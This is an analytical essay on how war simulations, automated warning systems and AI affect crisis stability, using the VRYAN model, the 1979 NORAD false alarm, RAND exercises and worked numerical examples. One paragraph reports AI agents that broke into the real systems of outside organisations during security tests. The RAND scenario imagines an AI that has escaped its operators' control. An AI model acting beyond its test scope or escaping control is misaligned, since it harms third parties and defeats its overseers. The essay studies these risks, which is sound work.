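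A country's score could fall even if it lost nothing. If Soviet power had stayed at 60 while American power grew by a third, the Soviet score would have dropped to 45. The KGB built the model on the premise that the United States might attack once it had decisive superiority, so American growth counted as evidence of danger whatever American leaders intended. That premise may have been mirror-imaging, since Soviet military writers held that launching a massed nuclear strike first gave a side an overwhelming advantage.

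The weights are also open to doubt. The KGB reportedly based them on the factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War, in which factories and manpower had years to make a difference. A nuclear war could be over in hours, and a weaker country can deter a stronger one if enough of its missiles survive. The Board cited American simulations, built to approximate VRYAN, in which, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their military objectives. That is still about 1,500 warheads, enough to destroy every large city in the United States. Planners could therefore see the same result as a disaster or as a second-strike capability, depending on whether they wanted to win the war or prevent it.

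The Board described VRYAN as a program that would warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. A partly blacked-out passage refers to such an attack within weeks of the score dropping below 40. But the Board found no evidence that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, had based any plans on the score, and it couldn't tell how much the monthly reports influenced the few members involved. It suspected that the reports did have influence, because nearly all the top leaders had trained as engineers and the model was presented as scientific.

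### What did Soviet leaders fear in 1983?

The score was falling while relations with the United States worsened. In 1981 the KGB and its allies also began a large effort to look for signs of a coming attack, which historians usually call RYAN. From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet troops invaded Western Europe and NATO eventually launched an all-out nuclear attack. During the exercise the Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert.

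The Board concluded that there was "little doubt" that Able Archer genuinely worried the Soviets, as quoted by the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. In a 1997 study for the agency, CIA historian Benjamin Fischer also judged that Soviet fears in the early 1980s were probably real and not just propaganda.

In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles disagrees about how dangerous the exercise was. He used archives from several former Soviet allies and found no sign that their leaders, or Soviet ones, considered a pre-emptive strike during Able Archer. Soviet-bloc intelligence officers had watched earlier versions of the exercise and knew what it was for. Much of the story that the world nearly went to war comes from one man, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain.

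According to Miles, RYAN was still a research project in 1983 and couldn't have issued a warning. Its designers were still arguing over which signs to include and did not settle the final list of 292 until 1986. The proposed signs included full car parks at government offices, blood drives, museums moving their collections to safety and the mass slaughter of livestock. A month before the exercise, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told East German colleagues that the central decisions about the system were still to come.

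Part of the disagreement may be about two different computer systems. Fischer's *A Cold War Conundrum* describes an estimate from early 1981 in which the KGB used an older computer program and concluded that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War. A program for scoring the balance of power could have been producing gloomy results for years while the system for spotting an imminent attack remained unfinished. If so, Miles's evidence counts heavily against the claim that a computer nearly started a war in November 1983, but less heavily against the claim that one helped make Soviet leaders pessimistic. His case is strongest for countries whose archives are open, and most of the KGB's records are still closed.

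Even pessimistic leaders did not necessarily expect an attack. In July 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and later Soviet leader, told East Germany's security chief that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

In 1984 American analysts told the president that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board thought the evidence could not support such a firm conclusion, and blamed the analysts' overconfidence partly on mirror-imaging. The analysts knew that their own country was not going to start a war, so they found it hard to believe that anyone in Moscow thought it would. Soviet officers could have made the opposite mistake, because their own war plans often used exercises as cover for an attack, and the Soviet Union had used one to move troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968.

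American intelligence agencies may have added to the alarm. They sometimes gave double agents military material to pass to the Soviets, and the Board quotes an FBI warning that some of it could be read as evidence of plans for a pre-emptive attack. A government that feeds false data to a rival's warning system to hide a weakness or seem stronger can't control what the rival will conclude.

### How far does the rival trust its machine?

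VRYAN also shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge how much a government trusts its own computers. The Board thought Soviet leaders found the model persuasive, but Miles quotes officials who were much less impressed by RYAN, including the East German spymaster Markus Wolf, who called it a "burdensome waste of time". American experts with secret sources couldn't settle the question seven years later, so a government is unlikely to settle it during a crisis.

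A state's view of how often its rival's leaders follow their program's recommendations can decide whether a first strike looks attractive. Suppose Brask puts a 50 per cent chance on Arden's search program recommending an attack, and would do better to strike first once the chance of an attack reaches 40 per cent. If Brask thinks Arden's cabinet follows nine out of ten recommendations, it will put the chance of an attack at 45 per cent, which is high enough to favour striking first. If it thinks the cabinet follows only one in ten, the chance is 5 per cent and Brask waits.

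People may accept a machine's advice too readily, which is called automation bias, or reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which is called algorithm aversion. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after seeing advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the machine's advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much, and this overtrust levelled off among those who knew the most.

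The experiment suggests that a short briefing on AI could make a minister more dependent on it. But the participants were members of the public making quick identifications with no lives at stake. A cabinet has advisers who can challenge the AI's advice, and it has much longer to decide whether to start a war than an air-defence crew has to decide whether to fire. The finding therefore applies more directly to officers who operate warning systems than to political leaders.

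Some governments might want a rival to believe that a machine is in control. A president who threatens nuclear retaliation over an island may be bluffing, because carrying out the threat could destroy both countries. An automatic system would retaliate without waiting for the president to decide. Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in *Out of the Loop* (2025) by surveying British members of Parliament and the British public about a Russian invasion of Estonia. They found that automated nuclear threats could be more credible than threats that left the decision to people, and could make respondents more willing to back down.

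In the island crisis, the search program's plan makes an attack worth 20 to Arden, and nuclear retaliation would mean a loss of 10,000. If Arden sees only a 0.1 per cent chance that Brask's president would order retaliation, the expected loss is 10 and the attack is still worth making. If Arden believes that an automatic system has a 50 per cent chance of retaliating, the expected loss is 5,000. But if the system also has a 0.1 per cent chance of launching by mistake in any crisis, the chance of an accidental nuclear war over twenty crises is about 2 per cent. Schwartz and Horowitz themselves regard such systems as extremely dangerous. Their respondents also assumed that the system existed, whereas a real government would have to prove it to a rival with good reason to suspect a bluff.

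The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter in the 1980s. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), from the National Security Archive, it could transmit launch orders if, for example, nuclear weapons had exploded and contact with the leadership had failed. A few officers in a bunker would make the final decision. Soviet leaders kept Perimeter secret, so it could not have made their threats more credible. But it may have given them less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because they knew their forces could retaliate without them.

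### A crisis with an unknown AI

In the 2023 CSIS games, the 29 players advised Green State, whose ally was in a dispute at sea with Purple State, Green's nuclear-armed rival. One group knew how Purple used AI, and the other knew only that Purple had it. Purple attacked the ally in the second round, and in the third it also hit Green's airfields, early-warning radars and intelligence satellites.

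In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24, ranging from quiet diplomacy to military pressure. CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in the kinds of response they chose or in how forceful those responses were on average. Over 60 per cent of players in each group combined different kinds of pressure. The groups' estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation did not differ significantly in the later rounds either.

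The averages may have hidden a difference. Players who didn't know about Purple's AI chose mid-strength responses 60 per cent of the time, apparently to probe what Purple would do, compared with 36 per cent in the other group. If every choice were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 25. But each player made three choices, and CSIS could have highlighted any of six levels of force, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

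Once the fighting began, players who knew about Purple's AI seemed to prefer different targets from those who didn't, though the difference was not statistically significant. Those who knew talked about disrupting the systems that helped Purple's leaders make decisions, to slow the war down. The others preferred to destroy weapons, because they could be sure what that would achieve. In the third round, the players without information about the AI chose a more forceful conventional response, and this difference was statistically significant. They hoped a strong blow would end the war, and it also made up for what they didn't know.

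With 29 players, the games could reliably detect only very large effects. If the groups had 15 and 14 members, their averages would have to differ by slightly more than one standard deviation for CSIS to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. On a yes-or-no choice, that is roughly equivalent to 50 per cent of one group and 93 per cent of the other choosing yes. The games would have missed an effect half that size about three times in four. Finding no significant difference in the first round therefore rules out a dramatic change in behaviour, but it can't show that AI makes no difference to how crises begin.

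The significant result also needs a second test, because CSIS compared the groups in at least six ways, and six independent comparisons have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one false positive. Small studies that find an effect also tend to overestimate it, for much the same reason that the best of 10,000 attack plans looks better than it is.

Both groups of players wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors to the region. Both worried that Purple's automated warning systems would mistake this for preparation to attack, but they decided the information was worth the risk. Some players expected the opposite error, because wars are rare and a system trained on past behaviour might treat extra surveillance as routine. That would avoid a false alarm, but the system could also miss preparations for a real attack.

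The games couldn't show whether the players' fear was justified. CSIS had written Purple's moves in advance, so Purple escalated however carefully Green behaved. Testing for a spiral would require two teams that could each see and misread the other's moves.

### The attack of 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 a test scenario made a massive Soviet missile attack appear on American commanders' screens. The scenario had entered the live display at the headquarters of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missiles and bombers, and the system automatically passed it on to other command centres. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would have directed a nuclear war, although he was not on board.

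*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) contains Defence Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines. But the Pentagon and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, also received data directly from the sensors. Within a minute, officers at both places noticed something was wrong. The launch-detection satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and the radars had picked up nothing from submarines. An emergency conference, one level below the one that would have brought in the president, declared the attack false in less than six minutes.

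Sources disagree on some details. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the all-clear took eight minutes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had increased their alert, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told in a 3 a.m. call that 2,200 missiles were on their way. The National Security Archive places this call on the same date, but Kimball places it in June 1980, when a faulty chip caused further false alarms.

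Early press reports blamed an officer for loading the wrong tape. According to the National Security Archive, the source was software for testing NORAD's computers, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. In response, Brown banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the live system without warning everyone concerned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *False Events* (1980) describes a similar mix-up elsewhere during a test the following March, when a radar site not yet in service took a simulated target for a real one.

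Independent sensors kept the 1979 false alarm from escalating, and a simple example shows how much they help. Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is one in 100,000, and the chance that the display shows a false attack is one in 1,000. When the display shows an attack, the chance that it is real is about 1 per cent. If the satellites would miss a real mass attack only one time in 100 and they detect nothing, that chance falls to 0.01 per cent.

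The same alarm is much more dangerous in a crisis. If the chance of an attack was already 1 per cent that night, the display raises it to 91 per cent, and the lack of any satellite warning lowers it only to 9 per cent. A government that thought its missiles would not survive might consider 9 per cent too high a risk to wait.

AI could weaken this protection by turning one report into several. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical exercise in which one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third recommends a response based on the briefing. If the exercise label is lost, an officer sees three documents that agree. Suppose the officer on the ordinary night treats just one such summary as a second, independent warning with the same one-in-1,000 chance of being false. The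 calculated chance of a real attack then jumps from 1 per cent to 91 per cent, even though the summary adds no new evidence.

Large exercises now create more chances for fictional data to leak into real operations. Eurasia Review points to NATO's Steadfast Duel 2026, which involved about 8,000 people, and to NATO's use of AI in writing exercise material. At about the same time, the US Army tested AI planning tools with British and Polish partners. Neither NATO nor the US Army reported such a leak.

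AI agents can also act on systems outside a test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the real systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, as the AI testing organisation METR described in August. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

### The misreading loop

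The most dangerous case is when each side's model treats the other's precautions as preparation for an attack. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear, with software estimating the chance of an attack. Arden begins its naval exercise near Tern Island, and Brask's model raises its estimate. Brask disperses its fighters and calls up reservists. Arden's model contains records of past wars in which countries did both shortly before attacking, so its estimate rises too. Arden then moves missiles forward to protect the fleet, and Brask's model raises its estimate again.

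Whether the loop dies out depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose both governments initially put the chance of an attack at 5 per cent, and the exercise adds 3 points to Brask's estimate. In one version, each point added to one side's estimate leads it to take precautions that add 1.2 points to the other's. In a calmer version, those precautions add 0.8 points.

| Step | Estimate that rises | If each point adds 1.2 | If each point adds 0.8 |
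|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brask's | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | Arden's | 8.6% | 7.4% |
| 3 | Brask's | 12.3% | 9.9% |
| 4 | Arden's | 13.8% | 8.9% |
| 5 | Brask's | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| 6 | Arden's | 21.2% | 9.9% |

Given Arden's plan for destroying Brask's forces, striking first becomes the better choice once Arden puts the chance of a Brask attack above 20 per cent. In the stronger version, Arden reaches that point at the sixth step, although neither government ever intended to attack. In the calmer version, the estimates level off at about 13 per cent for Brask and 12 per cent for Arden, and both states wait.

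Faster software can shorten the six steps, though it doesn't change the numbers in the table. If officers and diplomats need a week for each step, they have time to talk to the other side and notice that it is frightened. The whole sequence could take an hour if automated systems update every ten minutes and commanders have approved the precautions in advance.

Arden could weaken the loop by giving its model data on Arden's own recent actions. Suppose Brask would disperse its fighters 90 per cent of the time if it were planning an attack, and in 10 per cent of ordinary weeks if it weren't. If the model initially puts the chance of an attack at 5 per cent, seeing the fighters disperse raises that estimate to 32 per cent. But if Arden's fleet is exercising nearby, even a peaceful Brask might disperse its fighters 60 per cent of the time. The estimate then rises only to 7 per cent.

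In the early 1980s, American analysts lacked information about their own side's operations. The Board found that US commanders had a lot of freedom in how they exercised their forces, that some did so aggressively, and that officials often could not match secret American operations with the Soviet activity that might have been a response to them. A simulation that contained only Soviet moves would have had the same gap. Secrecy makes the gap hard to close, because the analysts who run the warning model may not be allowed to know about their own side's submarines or cyber operations.

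One side can also stop the loop by not reacting. In the table, Brask's estimate stays at 8 per cent if Arden takes no precautions after the second step. During Able Archer, Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe, saw that Soviet-bloc forces had gone on alert and advised against raising American readiness. The Board praised the officers' restraint but noted that they had acted on instinct, since nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might be afraid. It wanted analysts to weigh each explanation of a rival's behaviour by how likely it was and how much harm would result from wrongly rejecting it. By that standard, a 10 per cent chance that the rival is frightened can matter more than a 90 per cent chance that it is bluffing.

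Restraint is also dangerous, because a rival can exploit it. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal in 1973, and Israel mobilised at great expense that May for an attack that did not come. When Egyptian forces gathered again in October, Israeli intelligence took the build-up for another exercise until just before Egypt attacked. A model that had learned to classify Egypt's movements as exercises would probably have made the same error.

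## Does the need to keep forces updated create pressure to attack early?

A warning model trained on a rival's past exercises can fail as soon as the rival changes its habits, and so can a plan of attack. Arden's best plan depends on catching Brask's fighters at one base. Suppose Brask runs its own simulations, notices the same weakness and builds shelters on four airfields. Arden's planners run their search again, and the new best plan is to attack the fuel depot that supplies all four. Brask finds that weakness in its next simulations and buries the depot, which leaves Arden's model out of date again.

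Armies have always countered each other's weapons, but they learned what to counter mostly from wars, exercises and spies. A simulation can reveal a weakness overnight. Fixing that weakness may also just shift the danger elsewhere. RAND's *Space Competition and the Dynamics of Conflict* found that better defences against physical attacks on satellites led the adversary to other kinds of attack. RAND had used sophisticated AI methods to build its model, which was so complex that it was hard to tell which conditions produced which behaviour. Brask's planners could likewise learn that burying the depot had shifted the danger without learning why.

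### How fast do forces adapt?

The US Department of War wants this cycle to run much faster. Open Arsenal, one of the seven projects in its January 2026 strategy, is meant to speed up the work of "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". This intelligence is technical, such as a recording of an enemy radar's signals. An engineer might rewrite a jammer's software in an afternoon to match the recording, but a new missile still has to be built in a factory. The department also wants to send out AI updates "faster than the enemy can adapt", and has set up a board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. Its memorandum lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles to speed, and gives no example of a weapon developed in hours.

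The war in Ukraine is a better guide to what forces can do under pressure. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell, was about 70 per cent effective when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming, the figure was 6 per cent. Drone crews on both sides kept changing radio frequencies to escape jamming, and the jamming crews adjusted in response. New hardware took longer to spread. In 2024 Russia began using drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which made them immune to radio jamming, but they took months to become common.

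This speed gave neither army a lasting advantage, and the front moved slowly. Both armies were also learning from daily combat, which a peacetime force can't do. Some weaknesses lasted much longer than six weeks. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia to hit bombers at several air bases. President Zelensky said the operation had taken more than eighteen months from the start of planning, and Russia still had bombers parked in the open when the drones struck.

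In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon expects similar delays even with far better AI. An idea for a weapon has to get through physics, engineering and production, and then people or robots have to practise using it. Software will therefore probably change in days or weeks and most other things in months or years, which gives a rival time to see a change coming.

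### The arithmetic of a preventive attack

A state that expects to become weaker relative to a rival can have a reason to attack early. Suppose both governments know that Arden is stronger now and that Brask will be stronger later. A bargaining range exists, so Brask could in principle concede enough to keep the peace. But Arden would need the concessions to continue after the balance had shifted, when Brask would no longer have any reason to make them. Fearon described this commitment problem in 1995. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that it can cause a war even if neither side is mistaken, provided the shift is large and fast enough. A perfect forecast that both governments trusted would only confirm to Arden that its position was about to get worse.

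A two-period version shows how large the shift has to be. The fishing grounds around Tern Island are worth 1 in each period. Brask's chance of winning a war is p in the first period and p + D in the second. A war in the first period settles who owns the grounds in both periods and reduces Arden's payoff by c in each. Arden multiplies its second-period payoff by d, which is less than 1 because it values the future less than the present.

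If Arden attacks now, it can expect 1 − p − c in each period, so the war is worth

(1 − p − c)(1 + d).

If Arden waits, the most Brask can offer in the first period is all of the fishing grounds, which are worth 1. In the second period, Brask will offer only just enough to stop Arden from fighting, which is 1 − p − D − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + d(1 − p − D − c).

Both expressions contain d(1 − p − c), which cancels out when they are compared. Attacking now is better for Arden if

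dD > p + c.

The left side is what Arden loses in the second period because Brask has become stronger, and the right side is the most Arden can gain in the first period by keeping the peace.

If d is 0.9, p is 0.2 and c is 0.1, Arden attacks only if D is more than 0.3 / 0.9, or one third. Brask's chance of winning would have to rise from 20 per cent to more than 53. If Arden expects a rise of 40 percentage points, war now is worth 0.7 × 1.9 = 1.33 and waiting is worth at most 1 + (0.9 × 0.3) = 1.27, so it attacks. If it expects a rise of only 20 points, waiting can be worth up to 1.45, and Brask can concede enough to prevent an attack. With the same d and c, no rise is large enough to make Arden attack if Brask's chance is already above about 42 per cent, because that chance can't exceed 100. In this model, the danger of an early attack arises when a much weaker state is about to catch up.

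The threshold is lower if Brask can't or won't give up everything in the first period. If it lets Arden have 80 per cent of the grounds, D needs to be only about 0.11. Fast updates make a partial concession like this more likely, because Brask can install new software in a night, while a treaty may take months to negotiate.

The threshold also falls if the shift in power lasts longer, and in Powell's model the shift is permanent. If war destroys a tenth of the grounds' value, with d and p still at 0.9 and 0.2, a rise of about 15 points is enough to make Arden attack, even if Brask first gives up all of the grounds for a period. Powell shows that the same mechanism can produce pre-emptive attacks, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first.

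### Small updates and large jumps

A single software update will rarely change a country's chance of winning by 15 points, let alone 33, and the rival is making updates too. If Brask's repairs gain it 2 points a week and Arden wins back 2 by finding new weaknesses, D stays close to zero however fast both sides work. This is roughly what happened with jammers and drones in Ukraine. Arden has a motive to attack only if it expects to fall behind overall. Twenty 2-point gains that it couldn't answer would add up to 40 points, and would be as dangerous as one large jump if they came too quickly for the two governments to agree on new terms.

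Governments have feared jumps of this size before. In 1914 some German generals preferred an early war because they expected Russia to complete a large expansion of its army and railways by about 1917. The modern fear is of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of important tasks as well as people or better. Jim Mitre, of RAND, put "wonder weapons" first when he listed for the US Senate five hard national security problems that AGI poses.

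Whether a jump in military power causes a war may depend on whether rivals can see it coming. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, by the political scientist Nuno Monteiro, summarises his work with Alexandre Debs on shifts that come from a state's own military investment, as most large and rapid ones do. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, the state knows that investing would provoke an attack, so it doesn't invest. Preventive war therefore requires some uncertainty about what the state is doing. Software is easier to hide than a shipyard, so a move from hardware to software could increase that uncertainty.

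These claims are hard to check against history. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that a test requires data on the shifts in power that leaders expected, while the usual data record only the power that states actually had. A simulation of the balance of power in five years' time would at least record what a government expected, but it could also give a cabinet a date by which to attack.

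The cost of constant updating can also give a state a motive to attack. Powell describes a separate mechanism in which a state compares the long-term cost of deterring a threat with the expected cost of trying to eliminate it. Suppose that keeping up with Brask costs Arden 5 a year and that Arden gives each year 0.9 times the weight of the one before. The total is 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50, so a war with an expected cost of 40 looks cheaper if it would end the rivalry for good. If AI reduced the yearly cost to 3, the total would fall to 30 and the war would no longer look worthwhile. However, few wars end a rivalry permanently, so assuming that this one will makes the war look cheaper than it is.

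### The Cyber Surprise exercises

RAND has used exercises to explore how experienced people might react to a sudden jump in a rival's AI. Its "Day After AGI" series simulates the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in an emergency. Each scenario presents both an immediate crisis and a sign of larger changes to come. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes the results of "Cyber Surprise", which RAND ran in six sessions in 2025. The players were RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior national security officials.

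In the scenario, American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which can analyse, write and repair software. The United States has long had secret access to Chinese networks, but it starts to lose it as China fixes software flaws at unprecedented speed. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications companies. Others disrupt Taiwan as a major typhoon approaches. The evidence points to Beijing, but the attacker could also be an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, or somebody else exploiting the confusion.

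The players were very willing to escalate. Many wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use the remaining access, and some suggested trying to steal the system. Several argued that the United States had to use its access before losing it, because they feared a lasting shift in the balance of power. Yet the players had little reliable intelligence about what LING MAO could do or how close American systems were to matching it. They repeatedly said that governments needed to plan for this kind of crisis in advance.

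LING MAO began with a defensive step, repairing flaws in its country's networks. This makes a country harder to attack, which ought to strengthen deterrence by denial. But the United States had an advantage that depended on those flaws, so the repairs looked like a loss. A state with secret access to a rival's systems may therefore find even purely defensive updates threatening.

Chinese and American officials each accuse the other country of having such access to their critical infrastructure. In March 2026, a reporter asked China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs about the Pentagon's reported interest in AI tools that find flaws to exploit in a conflict. The ministry replied that the United States had been placing itself inside China's critical infrastructure since before AI was developed.

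The exercise provides suggestive but limited evidence. All the players represented the United States, so no Chinese team could explain itself or retaliate. The newsletter does not report how many players favoured each response. The loss of access came with attacks on the American economy, so some players may have wanted to retaliate more for the attacks than for the lost access. RAND could separate the two motives by giving half the groups a version in which China repairs its networks and no attacks follow.

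*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a similar result from a sister exercise about a race to build AGI, in which players who saw an advantage in building it first wanted a more aggressive response. This fits the arithmetic, since a player who expects a larger D has more to fear from waiting.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

A state that expects its rival's AI to produce a decisive advantage could attack the AI project instead of the rival's armed forces. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based a theory of deterrence on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI. They argue that if one state tried to dominate AI alone, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Rivals could start by spying and covertly disrupting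 the training of AI models, then move on to open cyberattacks and finally bomb data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect this threat to make each state hold back, and they call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction.

Monteiro and Debs's result gives this idea some support, because a state that expects an attack on a visible project has a reason not to start it. But this only applies if other states can see the project, and a satellite photograph of a data centre won't show a better way of training a model. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who contributed to Kreps and colleagues, expects outsiders to find progress towards AGI difficult to monitor precisely. A state might therefore sabotage a project that posed no threat, or miss one that did.

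The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also weak, because the sabotage threat is closer to a standing policy of preventive attack. A government that fears nuclear retaliation can stay safe by not attacking anyone. Under the sabotage proposal, a government could be attacked for doing research, and it would have to guess how much research its rivals would tolerate. Those rivals would also have a reason to act early, since sabotage would be useless once the research had succeeded.

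Sabotage may also only delay a rival's AI development. A developer can copy a trained model to another site, and a state that expects sabotage can hide or protect its data centres. After Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor, Iraq began a larger, secret nuclear weapons programme. In the two-period model, an attack on Brask's AI helps Arden only if it reduces D for long enough to outweigh the harm to Arden, including from Brask's response. Arden might hope that Brask would never know who was responsible. Mueller notes that covert attacks are hard to deter by threatening punishment because the attacker may not be identified.

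Fearon makes a more basic objection. He doubts that AGI would give anyone a decisive advantage over a nuclear power. He expects a disarming strike to remain too uncertain, and even a perfect missile shield couldn't stop bombs smuggled into a port. If he is right, D is small where it matters most, and states have much less reason to take extreme measures to stop a rival from getting AGI first. He allows that AGI could still help a state seize less important territory, so Tern Island would still be at risk.

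Mueller agrees that the facts may not justify an attack but thinks what leaders believe matters more. He also gives reasons why China might not attack American projects at all. Its leaders might be content for the United States to reach AGI first if they could then copy the technology and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company.

Two other contributors to the volume disagree about whether the race should go faster. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when no government knows what its rivals have, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed makes companies and states neglect safety and security. In the two-period model, a faster race would leave less time for suspicion, but it would also increase D because more would change in each period. Kreps's argument therefore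 depends heavily on the race also being more open.

RAND has since designed a game called Breakwater to study when the United States or China might attack the other's AI projects. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) offers observations and hypotheses from the first few plays, so it is too early to treat the game as a test of the sabotage proposal.

### Can rapid change deter an attack?

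The updating that makes a government afraid of falling behind also makes its attack plans less reliable. Suppose Arden's plan depends on ten facts about Brask, such as where the fighters are, which radar covers the strait and how its software recognises a missile. The plan has a 60 per cent chance of success if all ten facts are still true and a 10 per cent chance if any has changed. Suppose also that each fact has a 5 per cent chance of changing in any week. The chance that all ten are still true is then about 60 per cent after one week (0.95 to the power of 10) and 13 per cent after four.

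| Age of Arden's information | Chance that nothing has changed | Plan's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| New | 100% | 60% |
| 1 day | 93% | 56% |
| 1 week | 60% | 40% |
| 4 weeks | 13% | 16% |

Arden gains from attacking only if the chance of success is above 40 per cent. With information a week old or more, it does better to leave the island alone, even if Brask has changed nothing. This protects Brask only if Arden realises how often things change. A planner who treats a month-old simulation as current will still put the chance of success at 60 per cent and may attack.

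Fearon describes a similar effect in cyber operations. If both sides can get into each other's military computers, neither can be confident that a complicated operation will work. When something goes wrong, a commander may not know whether the enemy caused it or the equipment failed. Fearon thinks this could be "a mild force for peace" if both sides are about equally exposed. A side that could remove all of its rival's hidden access while keeping its own would find attacking easier, at least for a while.

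Past cyberattacks also give attackers reason to hesitate. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations with confidence, but expects AI to increase what such operations can achieve. Attackers could then lose some of the caution that this uncertainty creates.

Open Arsenal could weaken the deterrent effect in the same way. If Arden can turn new intelligence into a working plan within a day, its chance of success is 56 per cent and the attack looks worthwhile again. Changing one's own forces quickly therefore helps to deter an attack, while quickly exploiting intelligence about the rival's forces makes an attack easier. A project that speeds up both could strengthen or weaken deterrence, depending on which side is ahead.

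A plan that expires in a week can tempt Arden to use it at once, just as secret access to a rival's computers can. If Arden's search program usually finds another weakness within a month, Arden loses little by letting the plan expire. The temptation is much greater if Arden thinks it will never get another opening, as some Cyber Surprise players did when LING MAO began to close the networks.

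## What could states do to make simulation stabilising?

If Arden's plan will stop being usable within a week, its cabinet has little time to ask how the planners arrived at it, so most safeguards have to be in place before a crisis. Arden could adopt many of them without Brask's agreement.

### Checking a simulation before anyone relies on it

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear power operators write them for regulators, and AI companies have begun writing them for their models. A safety case for a war simulation would address the danger that a cabinet acts on a number from the simulation that nobody has checked.

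Arden's argument might start from a limited claim, for example that planners may use the simulation to compare plans but not to estimate the chance of winning. An auditor would then check each part of the argument, including whether the code applies the rules correctly, whether records of real exercises support the twelve hours allowed for dispersing Brask's fighters, and whether the AI playing Brask's president chooses much as people did in the same game. If the twelve hours turned out to be one analyst's guess, the result would go back to the planners before the cabinet saw it.

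*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) did something similar on a small scale, with language models playing simplified AI development races. The study checked that the game engine applied its rules properly and compared the models with human players before drawing any conclusions about strategy.

The researchers also cite a common view among specialists that unvalidated simulations are best kept for exploration. According to *GPS-Bench* (2026), a review of 35 studies that used AI agents to simulate people found that 15 relied on plausibility alone instead of validating their simulations.

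Safety also depends on how staff use a simulation's output. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise about AI in nuclear command, control and communications, run by the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank. Technical experts at the exercise thought that using a program to suggest ideas, which people then investigate, was easier to defend than using it to confirm a conclusion.

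No armed force is publicly known to require a safety case for its war simulations. One obstacle is speed, because under the US Department of War's 30-day target for new models, staff would often have replaced a model before a two-month audit of it was finished. Ensuring independence is another obstacle, since a team that writes its own safety case has a strong incentive to find it convincing.

### Reporting the failures

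Even a sound simulation can mislead if the cabinet sees only its best score. Arden's planners could instead report that the top plan takes Tern Island in 10 to 60 per cent of runs, depending on how fast Brask disperses its fighters. They could also report how many plans the program tested and describe some failed runs. *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) similarly argues that users of policy simulations should explore uncertainties with them and stop treating them as crystal balls.

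An AI adjudicator adds uncertainty of its own. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, a preprint from Monash University, measured how often an AI adjudicator gives different rulings on the same move. Epstein used 378 scripted moves from nine games about an AI security incident. For each move, the adjudicator set the number that a 20-sided die had to reach. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed, so any change in the outcome came from the adjudicator.

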